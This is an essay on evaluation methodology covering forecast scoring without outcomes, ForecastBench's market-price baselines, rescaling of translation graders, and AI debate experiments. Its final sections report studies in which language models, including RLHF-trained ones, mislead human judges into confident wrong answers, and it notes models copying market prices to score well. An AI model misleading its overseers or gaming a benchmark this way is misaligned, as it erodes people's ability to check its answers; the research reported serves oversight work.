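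Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, set out the conditions under which each method ranks forecasters correctly.

| | Proxy scoring | Surrogate scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in | Extremized average | Random label drawn from the others' average |
| Main assumption | The stand-in is unbiased | The stand-in's error rates can be estimated |
| What this requires of the claims | Many claims, with the same stand-in for everyone | Many independent claims of a similar kind |
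| What this requires of the people | Nothing beyond an unbiased stand-in | Many people, whose errors are independent once the truth is fixed |

Graders of AI answers often violate the last condition. If most of them miss the same subtle error, surrogate scoring penalizes a system that recognizes it. A single pair of error rates also won't fit both easy and hard claims when the two are mixed.

The methods have still done well at finding good forecasters. Wang and colleagues ranked people on 14 sets of forecasts using five scores that need no outcomes, including the proxy and surrogate scores. For each question, they averaged only the top-ranked people's forecasts, usually about a tenth of the group. These averages were consistently more accurate than four standard ways of pooling everyone's forecasts, and the choice of score made no significant difference. But picking the best tenth of a crowd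 is easier than ranking two good AI systems, because the differences in skill are larger.

The methods are hardest to check when there are no known outcomes, which is also when evaluators need them most. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes using surrogate scoring to elicit confidence in scientific claims, including some that nobody would test. Without outcomes, the researchers couldn't establish whether the people with the best scores were the best experts.

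### Two benchmarks with human keys

*Uncertain Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) is an early example of using human probabilities as the answer key when there are no outcomes. Crowdworkers read one sentence and estimated how likely a second was to be true. Given that a man is singing into a microphone, for example, they put the chance that he is performing on stage at 84%, and the chance that he is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium at 0.6%. The answer key was the average of two or three estimates for each of 61,597 sentence pairs. The paper scores systems by their mean squared distance from the key and their correlation with it.

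They also had new groups of three people estimate the same pairs. These people's squared distance from the key was 0.0759, slightly worse than the 0.0751 of a model based on BERT, a small language model from 2018. A version with extra training reached 0.0694. People's answers correlated better with the key than the first model's did, 0.70 to 0.64. Squared distance puts people at a disadvantage here because both the key and the new answers contain individual people's random errors, while a model trained on thousands of averages can smooth its answers. The same kind of model gave a 72% chance that a race car sitting in the pits was going fast. A system can therefore be closer to a human key than other humans are without judging the claims better.

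The meaning of such a score depends on what the answer key is for. The human average is the right target if the aim is to predict what people think, and extremizing it would make it wrong. If the test is instead of whether a system can judge how likely things are, the average is only a stand-in for the true chance, and the ranking can reverse without anyone noticing. Kamath and colleagues' newer inference benchmark has about ten times as many ratings per item, which makes the first kind of comparison more reliable but can't help with the second.

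Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Introducing FORECAST*, use a human key even though the outcomes are known. Their benchmark, FOReCAst, has 2,256 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, each with at least 100 forecasts. They check a system's answer against the outcome, but check its confidence against a "gold confidence" based on the crowd's last forecast before the question resolved. For yes/no questions, they take the probability P that the crowd gave the correct answer and calculate:

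gold confidence = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s = ln(P/0.5)/ln 2

| Crowd's probability for the correct answer | Gold confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.73 |

The gold confidence can never exceed 0.73. If the crowd is 99% sure of the correct answer, a system that is also 99% sure has a squared error of 0.07, while one that gives 0.73 has almost none. This is a strong form of anti-extremizing, and under the midpoint condition it favours the less confident system on any question where the right answer is nearly certain. The published scores also don't fit the formula well. One model has an average score of 0.82, which would require the crowd to have been badly wrong just before nearly every question resolved, so Yuan and colleagues may have calculated the scores differently. The models they tested, such as GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B, are too old for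 the results to apply to current systems.

### How ForecastBench scores market questions

ForecastBench, a benchmark that asks AI systems about future events, used human probabilities as the answer key only until the outcome was known. In the original design (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), some questions came from data such as stock prices, and others, called "market questions", came from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as the crowd's probability. While a market question was open, ForecastBench scored a system by the squared difference between its forecast and the previous day's crowd forecast, and it used the outcome instead once the question resolved.

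Karger and colleagues justified this by pointing out that crowd forecasts tend to move towards the truth as the resolution date approaches. Also, if nobody can predict which way a price will move, the later price on average equals the chance the event had when the systems made their forecasts, which makes it an unbiased proxy. But the later price takes time to become useful. If the price is 0.75 on the day of the forecast and still 0.75 the next day, a system that copied it gets a perfect score of 0, and a system that correctly said 0.9 gets a worse score of 0.0225. Their ranking may not reverse until news arrives or the question resolves, which could take decades for some questions.

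*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the benchmark's "gold standard" for open questions because a system can match it by looking up the market, without any forecasting ability. People can also see the crowd's forecast, but they usually have a reason to try to beat it. The paper therefore proposes scoring systems by how much they outperform the crowd, which lets the evaluator give every system the crowd's forecast.

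ForecastBench's main leaderboard now works much like this. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, announced the change in autumn 2025. They needed a way to compare forecasters who had answered different questions, so they began to adjust each score for the question's difficulty. For market questions, the difficulty is the market's own Brier score:

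adjusted score = (forecast − outcome)² − (market price − outcome)²

A system that submits the market price scores 0, and only a system more accurate than the price gets a negative score, which is better. The subtraction doesn't change how two systems compare on the same question. If the price is 0.75 and the true chance is 0.9, a forecast of 0.9 now has an expected score of −0.0225 and beats a system that copies the price. The midpoint problem disappears because the outcome is now the answer key and the human probability is a reference point.

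*The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous Dominus (2026), gives the most detailed account of the current scoring, based on the benchmark's public code and data as of 11 August 2026. The main "tournament" board adjusts scores using the market price on the day forecasts were due. A "baseline" board, for models without tools or market prices, instead estimates each question's difficulty from how all the forecasters did on it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, told Dominus that it plans to retire the baseline board. Dominus reproduced the published market score for superforecasters from their 57 resolved questions alone, so open questions no longer seem to count towards it.

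The leaderboard converts these scores to an index that *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) introduced in March 2026. For market questions, it adds the market's average Brier score C to the adjusted score, takes the square root, subtracts the result from 1 and multiplies by 100. Perfect forecasts get 100, and forecasting 50% every time gets 50.

Because C changes as new questions enter the pool, a forecaster's index can change even if they make no new forecasts. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and their adjusted score has stayed at −0.0173, but their index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026. Rankings on any given day aren't affected, because C is the same for everyone, but an index from April can't be compared with one from August.

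### Copying the crowd

Bastani and colleagues reported the copying problem themselves. Models on the tournament board receive the market's forecast in the prompt, and GPT-4.5, then the best model on market questions, mostly repeated it. Its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. The exact matches are better evidence of copying than the correlation, since good forecasters who work independently also tend to agree.

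Dominus calculated how well a forecaster would do by copying the market price given in the prompt. That price is about ten days old by the time forecasts are due, so copying it does slightly worse than using the market price on the due date.

| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, no price in the prompt (median) | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models, price in the prompt (median) | 68.1 |
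| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Best AI system, from CassiAI | 76.6 |

These models barely beat someone who always says 50% when they aren't given the price. They do far better when they are given it, but would improve further by submitting the price unchanged. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 score no higher than they would by copying the price. Someone who saw only a score of 68 might think the model was a decent forecaster, when nearly all of that score comes from the prompt.

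In a stricter test, 442 of 527 entries were significantly worse than the market, and none was significantly better after a correction for running 527 tests. CassiAI's system and the superforecasters came closest, and both would pass a single uncorrected test. Dominus describes the test as a comparison with the price the entries were shown, but the adjusted score uses the newer price from the due date, so the test is a little harsh on every entry. An entry could also do well on the board by looking up the newer price, and nobody can tell from the numbers whether any outside entry did.

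Bastani and colleagues, who made the benchmark, reply that copying a ten-day-old price isn't the best strategy, and that the baseline board shows what models can do alone. Scores on market questions improved by 0.036 Brier points a year there, compared with 0.015 on the tournament board. They also foresaw that models with search tools would find market prices, which makes a ban hard to enforce. The institute told Dominus that the due-date price is the right reference for systems that have tools. This seems reasonable, as long as the leaderboard also shows the copier's score, as Dominus recommends.

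Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, also objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the humans forecast once, in mid-2024, without working in teams, while AI systems answer new questions every two weeks. The difficulty adjustment has to make scores on these different questions comparable. It assumes that a forecaster's edge over the market doesn't depend on the question, but Dominus found that the average entry did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%. A set with many such questions would therefore make its forecasters look better. However, correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

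A system can be less accurate than the crowd and still add information the crowd lacks, so its edge over the crowd isn't the only thing worth measuring. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tested a system from the investment firm Bridgewater on 1,610 forecasts for liquid prediction markets. The system's Brier score was 0.126, compared with 0.111 for the market. A weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the system, scored 0.106, better than either alone. A leaderboard based only on the edge would rank this system below one that copied the market, even though the copy could not have improved the market's forecast.

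Alur and colleagues also scored open questions against market prices, much as ForecastBench originally did. On 1,750 open markets, their system's average squared distance from the price was 0.052 with web search and 0.091 without. They had blocked it from looking up the prices, so it couldn't copy them. On 64 markets that had closed, search also gave the better Brier score against real outcomes, 0.100 compared with 0.361. A market price can therefore be a good enough answer key for detecting a difference as large as the one between searching and not searching, but it's a poor one for deciding which of two strong systems is better, because the difference between them may be smaller than the market's own error.

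### Correcting only one side

Human probabilities also serve as a baseline for AI systems to beat. The evaluator scores both against outcomes but may recalibrate only one. Suppose a human panel and an AI system both say 0.75 for claims that are true 90% of the time. Both have an expected Brier score of 0.1125. If the evaluator doubles only the AI system's log-odds, the AI system's expected score improves to 0.09, and it looks like the better forecaster even though both gave the same probabilities.

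In their main comparison, Alur and colleagues correct their AI system's probabilities but not the superforecasters'. The system makes ten separate forecasts for each question, and a supervising model looks for disagreements among them and searches for evidence to settle them. The last step multiplies the log-odds by √3, or about 1.73, because language models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50%.

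| Forecaster | Brier score on 498 ForecastBench questions |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 0.1110 |
| AI system, plain average of ten forecasts | 0.1140 |
| AI system, with the supervising model | 0.1125 |
| AI system, final version with corrected log-odds | 0.1076 |

The AI system is slightly behind the superforecasters before the correction and slightly ahead after it. That lead isn't statistically significant (p = 0.15), and Alur and colleagues claim only that their system matches the superforecasters. They say a fair comparison arguably requires correcting the humans too, so they tried a range of factors. The AI system, with its factor of 1.73, stayed ahead even when the superforecasters were given the factor that gave them the best score, 1.72. Alur and colleagues chose that factor using the outcomes of the same questions, which gave the humans an advantage. The one-sided correction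 therefore doesn't explain the AI system's lead, although the main results alone don't show this.

Using the same factor on both sides isn't automatically fair either. A factor of 1.73 was almost ideal for the superforecasters but too small for the AI system, whose best factor was 2.27. Fitting a separate factor for each side on earlier questions would be fairer, but this also has risks. When Alur and colleagues fitted the AI system's correction on a different set of questions, its score was 0.1104, practically level with the uncorrected superforecasters.

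Whether to correct the probabilities at all depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone choosing which forecasts to buy should compare them in the form in which they would be delivered. Any correction then counts as part of the AI system, and the human forecasts should be pooled by the best available method, including extremizing if it has worked before. Someone asking whether people or AI systems judge events better should compare the uncorrected probabilities or correct both sides by the same procedure.

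How an evaluator pools the human forecasts can matter more than the correction. Alur and colleagues report that the superforecasters' average scored 0.1123 (lower is better), close to their median. For members of the public, the median scored 0.1450 and the average 0.1586. That difference of 0.0136 is four times the gap between the superforecasters and the final AI system. An evaluator could therefore make an AI system's lead over the public look much larger just by averaging the public's forecasts instead of taking the median.

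## Rescaling strict and lenient raters in machine translation

People who grade machine translations usually give quality scores from 0 to 100, not probabilities. A score of 70 doesn't predict anything that could later turn out true or false, so nobody can fit a recalibration curve to outcomes. But researchers have adjusted individual graders' scores since at least 2006 and tested how this affects the ranking of AI systems. The best-known rankings come from WMT, an annual conference where translation systems compete.

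The usual adjustment is to convert each score to a z-score, the number of standard deviations it is above or below the grader's own average. Kamath and colleagues refused to do this with their participants' likelihood ratings. Suppose a lenient grader averages 80 with a standard deviation of 10, and a strict one averages 50 with a standard deviation of 20. A 90 from the first and a 70 from the second both have a z-score of 1. Treating them as equal makes sense if the two graders scored the same translations, or large random samples from the same set.

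Rescaling can go badly wrong if the graders scored different translations. Suppose the translations of four systems deserve scores of 80, 62, 58 and 40, and two graders give every translation they grade exactly the score it deserves.

| System | Grader | Score | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 80 | +1 |
| B | First | 62 | −1 |
| C | Second | 58 | +1 |
| D | Second | 40 | −1 |

The second grader looks 22 points stricter because she got the two weaker systems. Rescaling raises both of their scores, so C now ties with A and beats B, although B is better. But if she had graded A and B and had been 22 points too strict, she would also have given 58 and 40, and rescaling would have been correct. We can't tell from the scores alone whether a grader is strict or graded weaker systems.

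### Rankings that depend on who else competes

In *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, Knowles (2021) looked for this problem in the conference's data from 2018 to 2020. For 21 language pairs, graders had scored single sentences in random order, and almost every batch of 100 included all the systems. For 25 others, WMT gave graders whole documents so they could see sentences in context, and a batch often had room for only some of the systems. In the English–Lithuanian evaluation of 2019, one system appeared in 51 batches and shared only 23 to 31 of them with each rival.

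If z-scores corrected only for differences between graders, removing one system from the data wouldn't change the order of the others. Knowles removed some translations, recalculated the z-scores and counted how many rankings changed. The table also shows how many changes there were in the groups of systems that WMT treats as significantly different from each other.

| Removed | Order changed, single sentences | Order changed, documents | Groups changed, single sentences | Groups changed, documents |
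|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 | 1 of 21 | 12 of 25 |
| Lowest-ranked system | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 | 3 of 21 | 10 of 25 |
| Highest-ranked system | 0 of 21 | 17 of 25 | 1 of 21 | 10 of 25 |

Plain averages would pass this test, since one system's average doesn't depend on another's scores, but they could still favour a system that happened to get lenient graders.

Removing translations also leaves less data, which alone could make rankings less stable. So Knowles also kept the human translations but divided their scores by factors from 1.25 to 10 to simulate worse translations. In the 2020 English–German ranking, a system called AFRL started slightly ahead of one called PROMT. Dividing the human scores by 1.25 or 1.5 put AFRL in a significantly better group than PROMT, and dividing them by 2 did the reverse, although neither system's own scores had changed.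 Most of the changes Knowles found were smaller, such as two nearly equal systems trading places.

### What a shift and a stretch can't fix

In 2022, WMT asked all the graders for six language pairs to score a common set of about 100 segments, most of them single sentences. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* (Knowles and Lo, 2024) used these scores to compare the graders. Among the 17 English–Japanese graders, one never gave a score below 52, while most of the others gave some below 25. Another put nearly all scores close to 33, 67 or 100, where the slider had tick marks.

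Z-scores can make the first grader's range comparable with other graders' ranges. They can't help with the second grader, because shifting and stretching scores doesn't change the shape of their distribution. Rescaling can also magnify noise. One grader used only five values, from 83 to 87, with a standard deviation of about 0.8. A one-point difference in her scores, which may be six pixels on the slider, becomes 1.3 standard deviations. A grader whose scores have a standard deviation of 20 would have to move the slider 26 points for the same effect.

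The graders also disagreed about which translations were better. Rank correlation is 1 when two graders put the segments in the same order and around 0 when their orders are unrelated. Between pairs of English–Japanese graders, it ranged from −0.10 to 0.69, with a median of 0.25. The median was highest for English–Czech, at 0.48, and lowest for English–Chinese, at 0.14. Rescaling each grader's scores with an increasing function can't remove this disagreement, because it doesn't change how each grader ordered the segments.

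WMT has sometimes calculated z-scores separately for each batch, which can reorder even a single grader's translations. A translation she scored 70 in a strong batch can end up below one she scored 60 in a weak batch. The lowest rank correlation Knowles and Lo found between a grader's original scores and her z-scores was 0.76.

### Stable rankings and correct ones

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, compared four ways of treating raters' scores:

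- leaving them alone
- multiplying each rater's scores by a constant so that all raters have the same average
- doing the same, then giving more weight to raters who marked more errors, on the theory that they had missed fewer
- converting them to z-scores

Professional translators had marked errors in translations of 181 documents by 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, and a formula turned the errors into scores. Three raters had assessed each translation, so Riley and colleagues could simulate many smaller studies by drawing different ratings from the data. They counted a repeat study as a success if it agreed with the first on the direction of every statistically significant difference between systems.

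Z-scores gave the most stable rankings, but sometimes only by a small margin when one rater assessed all the systems' translations of the same document. They helped more when raters got arbitrary mixes of systems, or when a few raters did most of the rating. Assigning all translations of a document to one rater improved stability more than z-scores did, roughly doubling it for English–German compared with arbitrary mixes. Riley and colleagues therefore strongly recommend assigning work this way and only weakly recommend z-scores.

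Knowles's results seem to show the opposite, but the difference is probably due to how much each rater assessed. In the largest English–German simulations, each rater assessed almost 400 translated documents, so a low average mostly meant that the rater was strict. With a WMT batch of only 100 segments, a low average could easily mean that the rater was given a weak set of systems.

Repeating a study can't show that its ranking is correct. An alphabetical ranking of the systems would come out the same every time, and so would the ranking in the example above if the second grader always got systems C and D. Riley and colleagues acknowledge that an adjustment could make rankings more stable while moving them away from the true order.

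Graders who share a bias can also produce a consistent but doubtful result. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality*, Haq, Castilho and Graham (2025) had crowdworkers score nine German–English systems and a human translation, using a second human translation as the reference. The scored human translation came last whether crowdworkers read the translations or listened to them, with or without rescaling. The researchers suspect that crowdworkers prefer literal translations and give lower scores to a human translation that departs from the reference.

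### When the adjustment picks the winner

Haq and colleagues also list the official WMT results for the same ten translations in 2022, with about 2,100 judgments of each. Some of the ranks depend heavily on the adjustment:

| Translation | Average score | Rank by score | Average z-score | Rank by z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-W | 70.8 | 1 | −0.023 | 2 |
| Lan-Bridge | 68.8 | 2 | 0.004 | 1 |
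| Human | 68.3 | 3 | −0.086 | 6 |
| Online-G | 64.1 | 10 | −0.057 | 4 |

Lan-Bridge won officially and was significantly better than Online-W by z-score, although its average raw score was two points lower. Rescaling moved Online-G from last place to fourth. This made the ranking fairer if Online-G got unusually strict graders, but helped it unfairly if its graders had seen unusually weak translations from other systems. If an evaluator publishes only the z-scores, readers can't see that this question matters. In Haq and colleagues' own text-only experiment, which had far fewer judgments, rescaling moved another system, LT22, from first place to seventh.

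Choosing better graders can change a ranking too. WMT has moved towards professional annotators who mark errors before they give a score, and used them for most language pairs in 2025 (Kocmi, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* that WMT's annotators still work too fast. They had new evaluators regrade English–Russian translations from the 2024 competition by seven systems and a human. The evaluators needed advanced English but not a translation degree, and received nearly the same instructions as WMT's annotators.

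| | WMT's annotators | New evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per segment | 34 seconds | 2.5 minutes |
| Errors marked per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 |
| Statistically distinct groups among the eight translations | 2 | 6 |

Unbabel's system fell from second place to fifth. Rescaling the WMT annotators' scores couldn't have had the same effect, since it can't add errors that a hurried annotator missed. Popov and colleagues concede that nobody can measure annotation quality objectively, so some of the extra errors may be matters of taste. However, the new evaluators also marked 88% of the errors that WMT's annotators had found, which suggests they were more thorough and not just looking for different things.

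### Anchor items

An evaluator can tell whether a grader is strict or was given weak translations by having every grader score some of the same translations, called anchor items. Suppose both graders in the example with four systems also score ten anchors. If both average 60 on them, the second grader is no stricter than the first, and her scores of 58 and 40 need no adjustment. If she averages 38 and the first grader 60, she is 22 points stricter, and the evaluator should add 22 to her scores. Knowles and Lo recommend calculating each grader's average and standard deviation on the anchors, then using them to rescale everything else that grader scores.

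Anchors add proportionally more work for people who grade less. In 2022, the typical English–Chinese grader scored 3,600 segments besides the 100 anchors, so the anchors were under 3% of the work. The typical English–Japanese grader scored only 800 other segments, so the anchors were 11%. A small anchor set can also be unrepresentative, and a person may use the scale differently when the other translations are much better or worse than the anchors. However, Knowles and Lo found that graders mostly kept the same range and habits on their other work.

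Anchors also allow a more careful model. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, a study of how people and language models rate summaries, uses one called the many-facet Rasch model. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) gives the formula for a five-point scale, where c is any rating from 1 to 4:

ln(probability of c + 1/probability of c) = quality − strictness − difficulty − threshold

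Here, "c + 1" is the next rating up, difficulty is how hard it is to score well on the aspect being rated, such as fluency, and the threshold is how hard it is to get from c to c + 1. The model estimates each grader's strictness and each summary's quality together, so it doesn't automatically treat a grader who was given weak summaries as strict. But this requires some overlap in what the graders rate. If the second grader alone had rated C and D, adding the same amount to her strictness and to the quality of both systems would leave every prediction unchanged.

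### Using only the order

Another option is to use only the order in which each grader ranks the translations. This removes the effect of strictness and of any other habit that preserves the order. But the rankings don't measure how good the systems are, and the evaluator can't compare translations that no grader has seen together. In the example, the first grader puts A above B and the second puts C above D, so B and C can't be ranked against each other. WMT used orderings for its official rankings until 2016, and a system could rank lower just because graders often compared it with a human translation. WMT switched to scores partly to avoid this.

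Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that scores can be more useful than their order alone even when nobody knows how graders distort the scale, contrary to what many researchers have assumed. They consider two items and two reviewers, with each reviewer scoring one item, assigned at random. Neither reviewer ranks one item against another, so a method that uses only orderings can't do better than a coin toss. Always picking the item with the higher score can be just as bad, because a very lenient reviewer's item would win regardless of its quality.

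But the size of the gap between the scores contains some information. Suppose the lenient reviewer would give the better item 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, while the strict reviewer would give them 0.4 and 0.3. If the lenient reviewer gets the better item, the scores are 0.9 and 0.3, a gap of 0.6. If she gets the worse one, they are 0.7 and 0.4, a gap of only 0.3. When one reviewer's item always gets the higher score, the gap is always larger if that item is the better one. Wang and Shah therefore pick the higher-scored item with a probability that grows with the gap d:

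probability = (1 + d/(1 + d))/2

In the example, this picks the better item 69% of the time under the first assignment and 38% under the second, for an average of 53.6%. The average is above 50% no matter how the reviewers distort the scale, as long as each would score the better item higher and the assignment is random. Wang and Shah extend the result to rankings of many items.

The randomized rule's guarantee comes with a loss of accuracy when the reviewers are well calibrated. If both would give the items 0.9 and 0.7, picking the higher score is always right, while the randomized rule is right only 58% of the time. Few evaluators would rank AI systems by a partly random method for such a small gain, but the proof shows that discarding the scores loses information. Simple corrections can also do harm. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, programme chair of a large machine-learning conference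 in 2012, on adjusting reviewers' scores: "we experimented with reviewer normalization and generally found it significantly harmful".

Graders can also score translations while comparing them directly. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) showed professional translators up to four English–Japanese translations of a document side by side, had them score each from 0 to 100, and ranked the systems by plain averages. With three translations on screen instead of one, the time per segment fell from 78 to 54 seconds, and the average difference between two people's scores for the same translation fell from 20 points to 17. A translation scored about half a point lower on average when it appeared beside a stronger one. Each person eventually saw every system's translation of a document, so strictness affected all the systems about equally and the researchers did not need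 to rescale the scores.

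## When the tested system changes the grader's confidence

A strict grader of translations is usually strict with every system, so an evaluator can treat strictness as the grader's own habit. But the system being tested can cause a grader's overconfidence. A chatbot that argues well for a wrong answer may leave a grader 95% sure of it. If the evaluator fits a recalibration curve to the grader's sessions with that chatbot, the corrected score hides how overconfident the chatbot made her.

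The argument against such a correction has three premises:

1. The evaluation should show how a system affects the people who rely on it, including how sure they become.
2. Some systems make people surer without making them right more often.
3. A curve fitted to people's sessions with a system removes their overconfidence, whatever caused it.

If all three premises are true, the corrected score leaves out part of what the evaluation should show. The premise about curves follows from how evaluators fit them, though a curve with the wrong shape will leave some overconfidence uncorrected. Several experiments have tested whether systems inflate graders' confidence. The premise about the purpose of the evaluation is the easiest to dispute.

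### Two advocates or one

Most of these experiments compare two ways of advising a grader, whom the researchers call a judge. In a debate, two advocates argue for different answers. In a consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong about half the time.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tried both with human advocates, most of them student debaters. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the advocates had read and the judge had not, although the advocates could show her short quotations. After each round, she gave a probability for each of two answers and decided whether to continue. Her final score was:

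score = log₂(probability of the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of times she continued)

Apart from the penalty for length, this is the log score in base 2 with its sign reversed, so higher is better and a perfect score is 0. The researchers paid judges by the hour, regardless of their scores, but ranked them by average score on a leaderboard.

Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates, with an average score of −0.89, and in 74% of consultancies, with an average score of −1.24. A judge who said 50% and stopped immediately would have scored −1, so consultancy judges did worse on average than if they had guessed, even though they were right about three quarters of the time. The penalty for length lowered their average by only about 0.2, and confident mistakes account for the rest of the loss. Without the length penalty, they would have averaged roughly −1.04, while a judge who was right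 74% of the time and always said 74% would have averaged −0.83.

In consultancies, judges tended to be overconfident at every confidence level. In debates, they were underconfident when they were less than 90% sure and overconfident above that. When they were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time.

No single slope can correct the pattern in debates. Suppose a judge's 70% should be 80% and her 97% should be 88%. On the log-odds scale, correcting the 70% takes a slope of 1.64 and correcting the 97% takes one of 0.57. Adding an intercept to her confidence in the answer she favours would fit both points, but would also turn 50% into 77%, even though at 50% she doesn't favour either answer.

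This wasn't a clean experiment, because the consultancies began months after the debates and some of the participants changed in between. But it suggests that the judges' errors depended on who was advising them. Human advisers arguing for the wrong answer fooled them 40% of the time, while GPT-4, a much weaker advocate than current models, fooled them 13% of the time.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as advocates and 21 people as judges. Accuracy was again higher with debate (88%) than with a single adviser (78%). This time the judges were underconfident in debates, though the form capped their confidence at 95%. Judges differed most in accuracy and Brier score when a single adviser argued for the wrong answer, and some judges happened to get more of these advisers than others. With a separate curve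 fitted to each judge's single-adviser sessions, some judges' bad luck would therefore look like habitual overconfidence.

### Confidence before and after

Two newer experiments asked people for their confidence both before and after they heard the advocates, which makes it easier to see what the advocates changed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 with help from GPT-4o. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 and questions about technologies such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. Of their 507 participants, 80 heard a single adviser and 92 judged a debate on the same question they had answered beforehand. The others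 mostly took part in group discussions or answered a different question after the debate.

| | Single adviser, before | Single adviser, after | Debate, before | Debate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, accuracy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, Brier score | 0.266 | 0.335 | 0.272 | 0.231 |
| Carro and colleagues, accuracy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 41.3% | 57.6% |
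| Carro and colleagues, average confidence | 57.4% | 73.4% | 58.2% | 67.9% |

In both experiments, a single adviser hardly changed how often people were right but made their confidence a worse guide to their accuracy. In the newer experiment, the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 6 to 25 percentage points. After a debate, the gap shrank from 17 to 10 points because accuracy rose more than confidence did.

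Debate still left people overconfident. In the COVID-19 experiment, this was clearest when they were more than 80% sure. In a larger group that Carro and colleagues analysed, people who were at least 85% sure after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for the whole group. Confidence may be even less informative when the arguments exploit people's biases, since the most confident judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) were right less than half the time.

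The confidence levels in these experiments are less trustworthy than the changes in confidence. Both experiments used a scale from 0 to 100, and Carro and colleagues labelled the ends "not at all confident" and "extremely confident". Someone choosing between two answers should never be less than 50% sure of her choice, but a person who is guessing might well put 20 on such a scale. In the newer experiment, the debate group started 10 points less accurate than the other group, and the difference in their final accuracy could easily be due to chance.

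Comparing two versions of one model gives more direct evidence that the system is responsible. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested small models before and after training that rewarded them for answers people would probably approve of. The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but the share of wrong answers that graders approved rose from 47% to 70% on reading questions, with one version of the training, and from 30% to 48% on programming problems. Most graders made more mistakes after the training. On the reading questions, they were also more often 100% sure of a wrong answer.

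Wen and colleagues warn against reading these confidence ratings as probabilities, because their payments were not a proper scoring rule. On the programming problems, a grader who claimed to be certain earned $9 if she was right and $1 if she was wrong, while one who claimed to be 75% sure earned $4 or $2. A grader who had no idea would expect $5 from claiming certainty and only $3 from claiming 75%. This makes the ratings too high in general, but the payments were the same for both versions of the model, so they are unlikely to explain the change.

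### What a correction removes

Suppose a persuasive adviser leaves a judge 95% sure of the wrong answer. She gives the right answer 5%, so her log score is log₂(0.05) = −4.32, leaving aside any penalty for length. An LLO curve with a slope of 0.5 and no intercept raises that 5% to 18.7%, which improves her score to −2.42. Had she been 95% sure of the right answer, the same correction would have lowered her score from −0.07 to −0.30. The correction therefore raises a system's score most on the questions where the system left her most confident in a wrong answer.

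A rough calculation shows how much this could matter for the COVID-19 claims. After the sessions, the Brier scores were 0.335 with a single adviser and 0.231 with debate, a gap of 0.104. The crudest correction would replace everyone's confidence with the share of people in their condition who were right, 60.0% for the single adviser and 70.1% for debate. The scores would then be 0.240 and 0.210, a gap of only 0.030. This correction alone would remove about 70% of debate's advantage.

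The correction wouldn't change people's answers, so debate would still lead by 10 percentage points in accuracy. But the score would no longer show that a single adviser had made people's confidence much less reliable, which matters to anyone who decides how carefully to check an answer by how sure they feel.

### If the graders were calibrated

A critic could reply that overconfidence is a human weakness, and that the evaluator only wants to know what graders would conclude if they were calibrated. That is reasonable in some cases, such as when a company uses debates to label training data and regularly checks a random sample of the labels against known outcomes. The company will correct the judges' probabilities before using them, so the corrected score measures what it will get. It would have to refit the recalibration curve whenever it changed the advocates, since more training can make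 the same model more misleading.

The reply fails when people act on their own confidence. A patient who is 95% sure after talking to a chatbot won't recalibrate that number before deciding whether to see a doctor. It also fails when nobody can find out the right answers. Researchers developed debate largely for questions that people can't check themselves. In experiments, researchers know the answers and can fit a recalibration curve, but a judge in real use might have no known answers to fit one to, in which case the evaluator would be giving the system credit for a correction that nobody could make.

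Correcting a judge's probabilities afterwards also doesn't show what she would have done if she had been calibrated from the start. The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment decided when to stop, and in a quarter of the debates they got wrong, they had stopped after only one round. A judge who realized she was 80% sure instead of 95% might have asked for another round and changed her mind.

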